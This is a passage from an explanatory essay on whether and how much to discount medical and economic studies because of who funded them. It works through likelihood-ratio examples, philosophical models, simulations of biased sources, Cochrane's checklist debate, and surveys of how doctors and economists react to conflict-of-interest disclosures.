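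| Who paid | Negative if the product works | Negative if it doesn't | Weight of a negative result | Weight of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The maker | 10% | 70% | 7 to 1 against | 3 to 1 in favour |
| Nobody with a stake | 30% | 90% | 3 to 1 against | 7 to 1 in favour |
| A rival | 59% | 98% | 1.7 to 1 against | 20 to 1 in favour |

A negative study funded by a rival is the weakest evidence of the three kinds of negative study. A reader who started at even odds would put the chance that the product is useless at 62% after reading it, compared with 75% after an independent negative study. A rival-funded study is most informative when it favors the product, because that finding goes against the rival's interest.

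If the maker reports a success and the rival a failure, the two results together are weak evidence, counting only 1.8 to 1 in favour of the product. With tilts of this size, this disagreement occurs 53% of the time if the product works and 29% if it doesn't. Agreement is much more informative. Two failures count about 12 to 1 against the product, and two successes about 59 to 1 in favour. These are slightly stronger than the 9 to 1 and 49 to 1 from two independent studies that agree.

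The equal tilt is an assumption, and Kelly's figures suggest that the rival's may be somewhat smaller, which would bring its negative studies closer to the independent ones. Whatever the size, a reader who shrinks the maker's estimates because of its stake should correct a rival's in the opposite direction. A reader who takes 2 points off the back-pain company's result should also ask whether a competitor's 1-point result for the same drug should be nearer 3, and whether the competitor gave patients a fair dose.

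## Whether the funder's identity is itself a reason to discount

The calculations for makers and rivals assumed that the reader knew how much each of them biased its results. In practice, a reader usually knows only who paid for a study and how the paper describes its methods. The argument for discounting a study because of its funder, even when its methods look sound, has four steps.

1. Studies that a product's maker funds favour the product more often than comparable studies with other funding.
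2. The faults that a reader can find in the methods don't explain the whole difference.
3. Readers can't check for the rest one study at a time, because its causes usually leave no trace in the paper.
4. A sponsored study with no visible fault therefore belongs to a group in which hidden faults are more common, so it deserves less weight than a study that looks the same but has no such sponsor.

Several writers have defended some version of this. The philosophers Casini and Landes (2024) discuss three of them in *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*. Two of the three made broader arguments. Ioannidis (2008) called for a "rational down-adjustment of effect sizes" for newly discovered effects in general, and Stegenga (2018) argued that confidence in medical treatments as a whole should be much lower than it is. The third, Fuller (2018), comes closest to the fourth step.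 He separates evidence about a treatment, such as a trial result, from evidence about how such results come about, such as a survey showing that company trials are more often favourable. The survey isn't direct evidence about the treatment, but it affects how far to trust the trial. Fuller accepts that the sponsorship effect has several possible explanations, and he thinks that together they require some loss of confidence, though he doesn't say how much. Resnik and Elliott (2013) proposed giving industry-funded research less weight, as Holman and Bruner (2017) note in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*.

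An invented example shows how belonging to a group can count against each member. Suppose 100 company trials all look sound, but in 20 of them the company has done something that guarantees a positive result. The other 80 are as good as independent trials, which come out positive 70% of the time if the drug works and 10% if it doesn't. Overall, company trials then come out positive 76% of the time if the drug works (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%) and 28% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a positive result falls from 7 to 2.7. This lower ratio applies to all 100 trials because the reader can't tell which 20 had a guaranteed result.

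Industry-funded drug studies tend to favor the sponsor's product, although Nejstgaard and colleagues found a clear difference only where the funder could influence the trial. There is also good evidence that visible faults in the studies don't explain the whole gap. Lundh's Cochrane review found that standard risk-of-bias items didn't explain it, and Casini and Landes cite two older surveys in which the link remained after adjustment for factors such as methodological quality, sample size and medical specialty.

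Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging, is an extreme case of results differing by funder. Reutlinger (2020), in *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias*, cites a 2005 survey by vom Saal and Hughes in which 90% of publicly funded studies of low doses reported significant effects and none of the industry-funded studies did. Part of the reason was that some of the studies used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen-like chemicals. But after vom Saal and Hughes removed every study that used this strain, 94 of 98 government-funded studies still reported effects, compared with 0 of 8 industry-funded ones, a gap that the choice of rat can't explain. These are counts of significant results, however, so they don't show which group was nearer the truth.

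If visible faults don't explain the gap between industry-funded and independent results, hidden faults may not be the only cause. Companies may test better products, and Oostrom's figures suggest that missing trials account for much of the gap in psychiatry.

A reader who has the protocol and the data as well as the paper can rule out more hidden faults. A doctor who has only the paper may therefore have reason to discount a trial, even if a statistician who has rerun the analysis on the full dataset has none.

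### Objections to the argument

Many industry scientists object that the discount judges a study by its source instead of its content. Holman and Bruner cite Conrad and Becker (2011) for the view that science assesses facts independently of authors' personal qualities. They also quote Brain, Stavely and Ortego (2016), who call suspicion of industry scientists "completely irrational" because these scientists trained at the same universities, often in the same laboratories, as everyone else.

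The objection would be decisive against someone who rejected a mathematical proof because of who paid the mathematician, since a reader can check each step of a proof. A trial report is closer to testimony, because the reader mostly has to take its authors' word that staff couldn't foresee the treatment assignments and that they chose the main outcome in advance.

On Reutlinger's more careful account, sponsor-biased research is faulty because the researchers make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. He treats the sponsor's money as a possible cause of the fault, not the fault itself. In two industry studies of bisphenol A, the researchers also gave some animals DES, a synthetic oestrogen already known to cause cancer, to check that the animals could respond. The DES had no detectable effect, so the lack of an effect from bisphenol A was very weak evidence that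 it was safe. A critic can explain this without mentioning the funder. But the published articles didn't identify DES as a check, so someone reading only the articles could easily have missed the problem. Knowing who funded the studies would have given that reader a reason to ask for more detail about them.

Another objection, from Casini and Landes, is that an unqualified discount is an epistemic injustice, because it punishes well-designed studies for belonging to a suspect class. In the example of 100 company trials, 80 had nothing wrong with them, but the likelihood ratio fell to 2.7 for all 100. This harms honest researchers, but a doctor who ignored what she knew about the group would prescribe useless drugs more often. The unfairness is a good reason to let honest researchers show that their trials are among the 80, for instance by releasing their data.

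A discount for industry funding can correct for the same bias twice, for instance when a reviewer includes a company's failed trials and also subtracts the full sponsorship effect. The discount should cover only the bias that remains after the reviewer's other corrections, and the size of that bias is very uncertain.

If readers took the same amount off every sponsored study's result, companies would also have less reason to run good studies. Suppose two companies each have a painkiller that truly lowers pain by 5 points, and readers subtract 2 points from any company's result. The company that reports 5 gets credit for 3, while the one that inflates its result to 7 gets credit for 5.

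Readers can avoid this by making the discount depend on who controlled the trial. Suppose that having a university hold the data and do the analysis cuts the share of company-funded trials with the hidden fault from 20 in 100 to 5 in 100. The ratio for a positive result then rises from 2.7 to 4.9, so the company gains by giving up control. Elliott's *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* (2014) supports a similar position. He concludes that criteria that ignore funding will often be ineffective or impractical, but that only some conditions put research at much more serious risk of corruption.

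The hardest objection to answer in general terms is that company money also buys better trials. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt (2024) make this point in *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*. Companies expect regulators to examine their results, and they hire contract research organisations that supervise clinics more closely than publicly funded trials usually can. Readers can give credit for better design where the paper shows it, but the paper may show little of how closely the clinics were supervised. The parts of a company trial that readers can't see can therefore include advantages as well as faults, and whether they justify a discount depends on which are larger.

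### Better design and hidden bias in one calculation

Casini and Landes built a model to weigh the two against each other. They start from the principle of total evidence, set out by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in 1947, which requires people to judge a hypothesis on all the evidence they have. People break this rule if they leave out sponsored studies or include them but ignore who paid.

In the model, a conflict of interest affects a trial's result in two ways. It tends to improve the trial's quality, and a high-quality trial is more likely to be positive if the treatment works and less likely if it doesn't. It can also introduce hidden bias, which makes a positive result more likely whether or not the treatment works. Casini and Landes treat commercial sponsorship as a good, though imperfect, sign of a conflict.

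Casini and Landes first ask whether quality alone could explain the sponsorship effect. They assume that at most 90% of trials with a conflict of interest are of high quality, compared with 50% of the others. If funding affected results only through quality, its effect would be largest if low-quality trials were never positive. Trials with a conflict would then be positive 90/50 = 1.8 times as often as the others. The surveys they cite report that trials with a conflict are between 1.3 and 4 times as likely to be positive. They conclude that a rational reader has to accept some effect of funding beyond quality.

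The comparison is weaker than it looks at the top of that range, because the figure of 4, from a 2003 review led by Joel Lexchin, is an odds ratio. If half of independent trials are favourable, an odds ratio of 4 means that 80% of company trials are, which is only 1.6 times the independent share.

But the ceiling of 1.8 is also much too high, which helps their case. Casini and Landes assume that only between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the treatments tested have significant benefits, and that low-quality trials produce more false positives. On those assumptions, better quality would tend to make company trials positive less often than others, so even a ratio of 1.3 needs another explanation. That success rate is very pessimistic for drugs that have reached late-stage trials. The model also assumes that companies and other funders test equally promising treatments, and if companies test better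 ones, some of the remaining gap isn't bias.

Even if hidden bias exists, a positive company trial can be stronger evidence than a positive independent one. Suppose careful trials are positive 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% if it doesn't, while careless trials are positive 60% and 15% of the time. Half of independent trials are careful, compared with 90% of company trials. Hidden bias then adds 12 percentage points to a company trial's chance of a positive result if the drug works, and either 4 or 24 points if it doesn't. A positive result from an independent trial is 7 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. For a company trial, the ratio is 9 if bias adds 4 points and 3 if it adds 24.

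| Kind of trial | Positive if the drug works | Positive if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Company, no hidden bias | 78% | 6% | 13 |
| Company, few extra false positives | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Company, many extra false positives | 90% | 30% | 3 |

In the last two rows, a company trial detects a working drug 90% of the time, and only the false-positive rate differs. A reader should give a positive company trial more weight than a positive independent one if the company trial's ratio is 9, but less if it is 3. The two deserve equal weight when the company trial's false-positive rate is about 13% (90/7).

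Casini and Landes prove the general rule. A positive result from a trial with a conflict of interest supports the treatment more strongly than one from a trial without a conflict exactly when

P(positive | works, conflict) ÷ P(positive | doesn't work, conflict) > P(positive | works, no conflict) ÷ P(positive | doesn't work, no conflict).

They also prove that neither quality nor funding is always more important to know. In the example, a careless independent trial has a ratio of 60/15 = 4. A careful company trial has a ratio of about 10 (92/9) if hidden bias adds few false positives and about 3 (92/29) if it adds many.

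A reader can't tell from the sponsorship effect alone which row of the table applies, because the same effect could warrant a large discount or none. If half of all drugs tested work, independent trials in the example are positive 40% of the time, and Lundh's risk ratio of 1.27 would make company trials positive 50.8% of the time. If company trials detect 90% of working drugs, their false-positive rate must be 11.6%, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of 7.8, slightly better than the independent trial's 7. If they detect only 75%, the false-positive rate must be 26.6% and the likelihood ratio is 2.8.

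To choose between these, a reader would need to know how often company trials succeed with drugs that don't work. That is hard to measure because it requires an independent way to identify those drugs. Casini and Landes accept that the available research may not establish the numbers precisely enough to show whether funding strengthens or weakens a result. Their model also covers only a single study with a yes-or-no outcome, so a reader can't use it to work out how many points to take off an estimated benefit.

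### When a sponsor influences a whole field

A reader who weighs one study correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion if a company has influenced which studies exist and who hears about them. Philosophers have used computer simulations to show how such influence could work, but the percentages in these simulations depend on invented settings and don't measure any real field.

In *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, Holman and Bruner (2015) simulate doctors choosing between two drugs. Drug A helps 51% of patients and drug B, which a company sells, helps 50%. In each round, every doctor gives her patients the drug she thinks is better and shares the results with colleagues in her network. The company tests only drug B, reports results that are 3 percentage points too high on average, and never changes its behaviour.

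Suppose drug A is better and all the doctors start out preferring it. Only the company then collects data on drug B, and its inflated results eventually persuade one doctor to switch. Her patients, and those of any colleagues who join her, provide honest data on B, and the doctors return to A. The company is then the only source of data on B again, so the cycle repeats and the doctors never settle on the better drug.

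In the second half of a 2,000-round simulation, six doctors in a loosely connected network used the better drug 42% of the time. When they all shared results with one another, they used it 63% of the time, because fewer of them had to discover for themselves that the company's results were wrong. But earlier work by Kevin Zollman, in which nobody was biased, found that loosely connected groups were more likely to reach the truth, because they didn't all abandon a good option after a run of bad luck.

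Holman and Bruner then let each doctor compare a source's results with her own beliefs and give the source less weight if the difference was too large to be due to chance. When the company's results were 8 points too high, doctors who could adjust their trust this way used the better drug 80% of the time, while doctors who couldn't almost never used it. The doctors detected a large bias more easily than a small one.

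Holman and Bruner suggest that something like this may be better than treating all well-designed trials alike, whatever their source. But the doctors in the simulation respond to a source's record and don't know who funds it. They would also give less weight to an honest source whose results were surprising but correct, and doctors already persuaded by the company would keep trusting it. The simulation supports checking a company's results against other results where they exist, which is different from applying a fixed discount to every company.

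Holman and Bruner's historical example is DES, a synthetic oestrogen that American doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had failed to show that it worked, and the largest found more miscarriages among women who took it. Doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year in the 1960s, which Holman and Bruner blame mainly on the manufacturers' advertising and sales visits. Ignoring the manufacturers would have worked well here because good independent trials already existed, which is rare for new drugs.

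Holman and Bruner (2017) show how industry money can bias a field without changing any researcher's behaviour. In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the irregular beats stopped, which takes days or weeks. Companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure, and those researchers published more and gained influence. When Winkle found potentially deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Estimates of the deaths they caused range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands.

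To test whether selection alone could have this effect, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 researchers comparing a harmful drug with no treatment. The true success rate was 45% with the drug and 50% without, but each researcher's methods made the drug look somewhat better or worse than it was. A company funded those whose methods flattered the drug by more than a few percentage points. The money let them run more trials and train more newcomers, who adopted their methods. No researcher changed methods because of the money, but the community became less likely to reach the correct conclusion. The company could favour some researchers over others only because their methods differed in accuracy.

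Public funding made the problem worse when it went to the most productive researchers, because some of them were productive thanks to the company. It helped when the public funder ignored company-funded work in deciding whom to support.

The simulation assumes that all industry scientists are honest, which answers the complaint that critics accuse them of dishonesty. But a discount on company-funded studies would have missed other studies with the same problem, because by the mid-1980s researchers without industry money were also judging the heart drugs by the same quick measure. Assessing the methods could have caught the problem, since every paper named the outcome it used. However, a reviewer who relied on the field's usual standards, which company money had helped to set, would probably have accepted that outcome.

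A company may not need to pay for research to benefit from it. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes how American tobacco companies promoted independent studies that suited them. In 1954, the industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research on smoking.

In a simulation by Weatherall and colleagues, honest scientists test which of two options works better, and policy makers learn from some of these scientists. A propagandist also shows them every genuine result that happens to point the wrong way. Under many settings, the scientists all reached the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite. Part of the effect arose because policy makers could hear about the same study twice and count it twice. When the researchers prevented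 this, the effect was weaker but still present.

Small studies are the most useful to a propagandist because chance more often makes them point the wrong way. Suppose a new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%. A study that gives the new treatment to 10 patients will have fewer than 5 successes about 26% of the time, while a study of 1,000 patients will have fewer than 500 successes less than 0.1% of the time. A company that runs its own studies and publishes only the ones it likes therefore does best by splitting its patients among many tiny studies.

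Discounting studies by funder does not protect a policy maker when the promoted studies are independent. The policy maker would have to ask who picked those studies and look for the ones left out.

### The dispute over Cochrane's checklist

In 2013, Cochrane's methodologists debated whether to add funding to its risk-of-bias tool, the checklist its reviewers apply to each trial. Lisa Bero, a co-author of Lundh's review, argued for adding it because funding meets the definition of a bias, evidence links it to results, and the existing items miss its effect. She argued that her opponents were assuming reviewers could identify and perfectly measure every way money affects a trial. She didn't think overlap with other items was a reason to leave funding out, because risks of bias aren't mutually exclusive. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias*, a survey of published comments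 on the checklist, includes a similar argument from Roseman for covering conflicts of interest.

Sterne (2013) took the other side in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*. He saw little evidence that company trials had worse methods or involved more fraud. He argued that the main problems were unpublished trials, unreported outcomes and poorly chosen comparators. In the case of oseltamivir, he thought it made little sense to mark the published trials as biased, because the fault lay in the meta-analysis, which almost certainly lacked the negative trials. He called a company's dominance of the evidence "vital contextual information" that should make reviewers search harder for missing results and examine the comparator closely. He also wanted reviewers to compare all the available treatments, so that one company's choice of comparator would matter less.

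Sterne's argument is stronger on missing trials, because marking down a published trial does not recover an unpublished one. With reboxetine, a funding item would have marked down all 13 trials equally, including the unpublished ones that exposed the problem. Bero's argument is stronger on hidden faults within a published trial, and when reviewers could not get the missing data despite looking for them. Those reviewers still have to give the published trials some weight, and the checklist would rate those trials as if nothing were missing.

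Lima and colleagues are closer to Sterne. They think reviewers are misguided if they automatically rate industry trials as being at high risk of bias. But they don't recommend taking the results at face value. They point out that the industry-funded trials in the survey by Hughes and colleagues were smaller than others, more often used placebo as the comparator, and more often had a surrogate as their main outcome (a stand-in, such as a laboratory measurement, for what matters to patients). Lima and colleagues advise readers to check for spin, weak comparators and missing studies, and to be wary of small effects and subgroup findings. Readers can do most of this for any trial, but knowing who funded it helps them decide what to look for.

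Cochrane didn't add funding to its risk-of-bias checklist. *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists five domains in the current version: the randomisation process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. A separate tool, TACIT, covers funding, and Lundh, Boutron and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*.

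A reviewer using Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials* (TACIT) answers questions about a trial's funders and main academic researchers, decides whether the trial raises "notable concern", and records whether there was enough information to judge. A presentation of the tool distinguishes this concern from a finding of bias. The reviewer can then compare the results of trials with and without notable concern, or repeat the analysis without the trials that raise it. TACIT follows Sterne in keeping funding out of the risk-of-bias rating, but it gives funding a formal place in the review, as Bero wanted. On its TACIT page, Cochrane encourages reviewers to use an unpublished version of the tool, and the team planned to submit a paper on it in early 2026.

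TACIT doesn't give a number for the discount, and its comparisons need both trials that raise notable concern and trials that don't. If the company's back-pain trial raised notable concern and the public agency's didn't, each group would contain one trial, too few to show whether funding explained the difference in results. If a drug's maker had paid for and controlled every trial, there might be no second group to compare.

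To discount a trial because of its funder, reviewers also need to know who paid for it. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* covers meta-analyses published in leading medical journals in 2017 and 2018. Fewer than half of these reported who had funded the trials they included, so readers of the others would have had to look up each trial's funding themselves.

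## How much readers discount, and whether it is the right amount

Some readers trust a study less when they learn that a company paid for it. Experiments can measure how much less. To judge whether that is the right amount, researchers also need to know how biased sponsored studies are, which is harder to measure.

### Doctors and three invented drugs

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested how American specialists in internal medicine react to funding statements. Of the 503 invited, 269 took part. The team wrote abstracts for trials of three invented drugs, one each for abnormal blood fats, diabetes and angina. The trials had high, medium or low rigour, but all reported similar, statistically significant benefits. Each abstract either gave no funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or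 named a large drug company with which the lead author had financial ties. Each doctor read three of the 27 versions, which together covered every level of rigour and every funding statement.

The doctors recognised good methods and were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in rigorous trials. But they had less confidence in company-funded trials and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* gives the odds ratios relative to abstracts with no funding statement as 0.71 for confidence in the results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe. Relative to NIH funding, the odds ratio for willingness to prescribe was 0.52. O'Reilly (2012), in *Doctors cast skeptical eye on pharma-backed studies*, reported this as doctors being 52% as likely to prescribe, which overstates the difference. If 50 in 100 doctors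 would prescribe after an NIH trial, an odds ratio of 0.52 means 34 would after a company trial, a fall of about a third.

Kesselheim said that doctors marked down rigorous and weak company trials to a similar degree, according to Medical Xpress (2012). His team found this worrying because they thought suspicion was less appropriate for a large, blinded trial. But a hidden fault weakens strong evidence more. Suppose again that 20 in 100 company trials have a fault that guarantees a positive result. The likelihood ratio of a positive result then falls from 16 to 3.5 for a rigorous trial (80% power, 5% false positives), and from 4 to 2.1 for a weak one (60% and 15%). If only 5 in 100 rigorous trials have the fault, because rigour prevents some of it, their ratio falls from 16 to 8.3. The ratios for both kinds of trial then fall by about half, so marking them down equally can be correct.

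### The editor's reply

The study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with an editorial, "Believe the Data", by the journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen. His main argument was that a trial's validity should depend on its design, its data and analysis, and how fairly it is reported (quoted in Brody 2012, *NEJM: Overly Defensive, or Just Naive?*). Drazen added that patients take risks to produce the data, and that readers owe them "the courtesy of believing the data".

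Brody answered that readers can't tell whether the reporting is fair. He wrote that someone might have to read 8,500 pages of data to find out what was misleading in a seven-page article. Drazen had met this problem himself when he co-signed the 2005 notice about the three heart attacks missing from the Vioxx paper. Nobody could have discovered the omission by reading that paper. The risks patients take in a trial are a good reason for the sponsor to report it honestly, but they don't make it more likely that the sponsor did.

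Drazen also wanted doctors to judge the full study report, but Kesselheim's doctors had only an abstract and might have discounted less if they had seen more. A physician writing on NEJM's blog doubted that even a full article would be enough, because a trial involves too many decisions to fit into eight pages (*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians*, 2012). This supports some discount but doesn't show how large it should be. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* makes the same objection to arguments from scandals, since examples of company misconduct don't establish how much more common bias is in companies' trials.

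### Doctors who didn't discount

Two later experiments found little or no reaction to funding. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners one abstract from a set of 75 real company-funded trials. Naming the funder and the authors' financial ties lowered the doctors' confidence by 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The confidence interval ran from a 1.3-point fall to a 0.4-point rise, so a moderate discount is still possible.

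In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate an abstract about an invented antipsychotic. Its average credibility rating was 4.6 out of 10 with company funding and 4.8 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Yet the same psychiatrists agreed, at an average of 8 out of 10, that a company can influence results.

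The French and Dutch doctors read one abstract each and didn't know that the researchers were varying the funding statement. Kesselheim's doctors saw three different funding statements in a row, which probably made them pay more attention to funding. Doctors may discount industry-funded studies less in ordinary reading than his results suggest.

The psychiatrists gave more credence to negative results. They rated the abstract 5.1 when the new drug was no better than an established one, and 4.3 when it was better. They may have been allowing for publication bias, although the negative version also reported worse side effects. The difference was about the same regardless of who had funded the study. Psychiatrists who took the sponsor's interest into account would have trusted a positive result less, and a negative result more, when the funding came from a company rather than an independent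 source.

### The economists' survey

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, covered a wider range of conflicts. They surveyed 1,280 American adults and 1,246 economists, 469 of whom belonged to leading research networks. Participants read short descriptions of nine findings, seven from economics and two from science, and rated how much they believed each one. They then read a disclosure, such as a consulting fee the author had received from a company with a stake in the finding, and said how it changed their trust.

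The researchers converted the answers into percentages, counting "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20% fall and "seriously undermines" as 50%. On this scale, a conflict of interest lowered trust by 28% on average. The researchers chose these percentages themselves, so the differences between groups and between conflicts are more reliable than the 28% average. For the economics findings, trust fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading economists.

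The fall in trust understates how much less people trust a paper with a conflict than one without, because they allow for possible conflicts before they read the disclosure. Suppose a reader gives 100 points of trust to a paper without a conflict and 61 to a paper with one, and expects 39 in 100 papers to have a conflict. Before reading the disclosure, she gives the paper 0.39 × 61 + 0.61 × 100 = 85 points. Learning of a conflict takes her from 85 to 61, a fall of 28%, but the full gap between the two kinds of paper is 39%. Barrios and colleagues call this gap the CoI Discount, and they calculate it as

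CoI Discount = r ÷ (1 − λ(1 − r)),

where r is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to have a conflict. This separates how common readers think conflicts are from how biased they think conflicted papers are.

The researchers based λ on 551 papers that the *American Economic Review* published from 2019 to 2023, 38.8% of which had potential conflicts of interest. Few members of the public could have known that figure. If readers expected no conflicts at all, the discount would be only 28%.

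The discount varied greatly with the kind of conflict. The table uses a separate λ for each kind.

| What readers learned | Fall in trust | CoI Discount |
|---|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the results | 52% | 58% |
| The author of a paper on executive pay was seeking a board seat | 42% | 47% |
| The author had consulting fees from an interested company | 40% | 41% |
| The author had a research grant from an interested company | 34% | 35% |
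| A company supplied private data | 20% | 24% |
| The author had written a book on the same side | 12% | 13% |

A company's control over the paper affected trust more than the amount of money did. A $10,000 consulting fee lowered trust by 37% and a $1 million fee by 44%. A credit-card company's right to review the paper and control which findings appeared lowered trust by 52%, but when the company waived that right, trust rose by 12%. Nearly all the rise came from economists. The larger discount for company control fits the evidence from medicine, where Nejstgaard and colleagues found exaggerated effects mainly in trials that the funder could influence.

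Some of readers' discounting is harder to justify. When a ride-sharing company supplied the data for a study that favoured the industry, readers' trust fell by 27%. It fell by 13% even when the study went against the industry, although that source should, if anything, make such a finding more credible. Part of the fall may be because other researchers can't check private data.

Economists were also more forgiving in their own fields. Trust in a paper on a trading strategy fell by 15% among financial economists if its author had received $1 million in consulting fees, and by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms. Trust in a paper on supermarket mergers fell by 39% among financial economists and 23% among industrial organisation specialists if its author was a company's highly paid expert witness. Barrios and colleagues conclude that experts underestimate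 their close colleagues' bias. Experts may instead know more about how reliable work in their field is, but the two groups can't both be right about both papers.

### Comparing the discount with measured bias

The 39% measures opinion, and Barrios and colleagues tried to check it against actual bias. One check used research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. All the papers with central-bank authors found a significant effect on output, compared with half of the others. The team calculated that a rational reader who knew this should trust a paper 16% less if an author worked for a central bank. In the most similar survey question, about an economist who had been an expert witness for the government, trust fell by 14.5%.

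This agreement is weaker than it looks. In the team's formula, bias is the share of would-be negative results that come out positive. They set it at 50% by subtracting the share of unbiased papers that are positive (half) from the central bankers' share (all). But with those shares, every would-be negative result has come out positive, so the bias should be 100%, and the formula then gives a fall of 26%. Even a match for one fairly mild conflict would be little evidence that the average discount is right.

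For medicine, the team collected 53 articles that compared studies with and without industry ties. Among randomised trials, the pooled odds ratio for a favourable result was 1.26. At that ratio, if half of the trials without industry ties are favourable, about 56% of those with ties are. However, roughly four-fifths of the weight goes to one comparison of antidepressant trials, which had an odds ratio of 1.07 and a very narrow interval. Without it, the pooled ratio would be about 3.

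We can use the same model to calculate what discount these ratios would justify. Suppose a reader thinks a treatment has a 50% chance of working, then sees a significant result from a trial with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. If the trial has no conflict of interest, her estimate rises to 94%.

| Basis for the discount | Discount | Belief after a positive result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
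| No conflict | 0% | 94% | 16 |
| Pooled odds ratio of 1.26 | 11% | 83% | 5 |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 33% | 63% | 1.7 |
| Survey average | 39% | 57% | 1.3 |

A 39% discount here removes nearly all of the paper's evidential weight, though it sounds as if the paper keeps most of its value. The discount would be justified only if companies turned about two-thirds of their failed trials into successes. Even the 33% is probably too high, because it treats the whole difference in favourable results as bias.

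The survey average therefore looks too harsh for a typical company-funded randomised trial. It may be closer to right for older psychiatric trials, where Oostrom's sponsorship effect was about half the average benefit. Outside trials, the team's pooled odds ratios varied widely, from 1.37 for comparisons that drew on meta-analyses to 2.09 for cost-effectiveness studies and 22.4 for a group the team called observational studies. A ratio of 22.4 would justify ignoring a favourable result almost completely, but many of the comparisons behind it counted authors' conclusions, which are easier to slant than results.

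In the team's remaining checks, GPT-4 Omni, an AI model, gave answers similar to the economists', but it may have learned people's opinions from their writing. Leuz and colleagues found that disclosing industry ties made a medical article 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear on a list of important studies for family doctors. In the two economics journals that Barrios and colleagues examined, papers with conflicts received about as many citations as those without. People may discount less in practice than they do when answering a survey about conflicts.

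Barrios and colleagues propose that literature reviews, courts and promotion committees apply a consistent discount to conflicted papers, and they offer their own estimates as a first benchmark. A discount based on those estimates would include readers' mistakes, including the 13% penalty for findings that went against the company supplying the data.

### When authors don't disclose

Readers can discount a conflict only if they know about it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) looked for undisclosed ties in 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. The team searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, and companies' announcements of grants and fellowships. They counted a tie if an author had worked for or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, or had collaborated with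 their employees, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover. They confirmed every funding and employment tie by hand from a second source.

The team found industry ties for 49% of the papers, but only 13% declared a competing interest, and 20% revealed an industry link anywhere in the text, including the authors' affiliations. Of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one.

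The true share is probably higher, because public records omit most consulting, shareholdings and unrestricted gifts. When the team checked public records against the CVs of journal editors, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. But many of these ties are weak grounds for suspicion. The most common kind was past collaboration. For example, a paper about Twitter counted as tied if an author had recently written a different paper with a Microsoft employee.

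When some authors hide their ties to industry, readers should put less trust in every paper that declares none. Suppose a paper with ties deserves 61% of the trust that an independent paper deserves, and 42% of the papers that declare no interests have ties anyway. A reader who knows these figures but can't tell which papers have ties should give each of them 0.42 × 61% + 0.58 × 100% ≈ 84%. Hiding a tie therefore raises a paper's trust from 61% to 84%, while independent papers get 84% instead of the 100% they deserve. Barrios and colleagues describe this as independent papers subsidising conflicted ones. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that some authors had deliberately left out their conflicts to protect their credibility.

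The credit-card question suggests that readers already make such an allowance. Trust fell by 52% if the company could review the results and rose by 12% if it couldn't. The fall and the rise would average out to zero if readers had initially assumed that about one in five such papers gave the company the right to review the results.

Independent authors would gain by proving that they have no ties, but this is hard to do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that such authors replace the standard competing-interests phrase with a specific statement that they have had no funding, collaboration or employment with any social media company. A specific statement is riskier to fake, but readers still have to believe it. In the economists' survey, 78% said their own past disclosures had been adequate, while only 2% gave an unqualified yes when asked about economists in general.

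Barrios and colleagues want journals to enforce their own disclosure rules and to publish the agreements under which companies supply data. Readers could then check the contract to see whether the company had given up its right to review the results.

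## Why regulators judge studies by method and not by funder

Drug and pesticide regulators nearly always know who paid for a study, though journal readers may struggle to find out. A company that wants approval for a product has to pay for the tests and submit the results. This spares taxpayers the cost and puts the burden of proof on the firm that will profit, so the product stays off the market if the evidence is inadequate.

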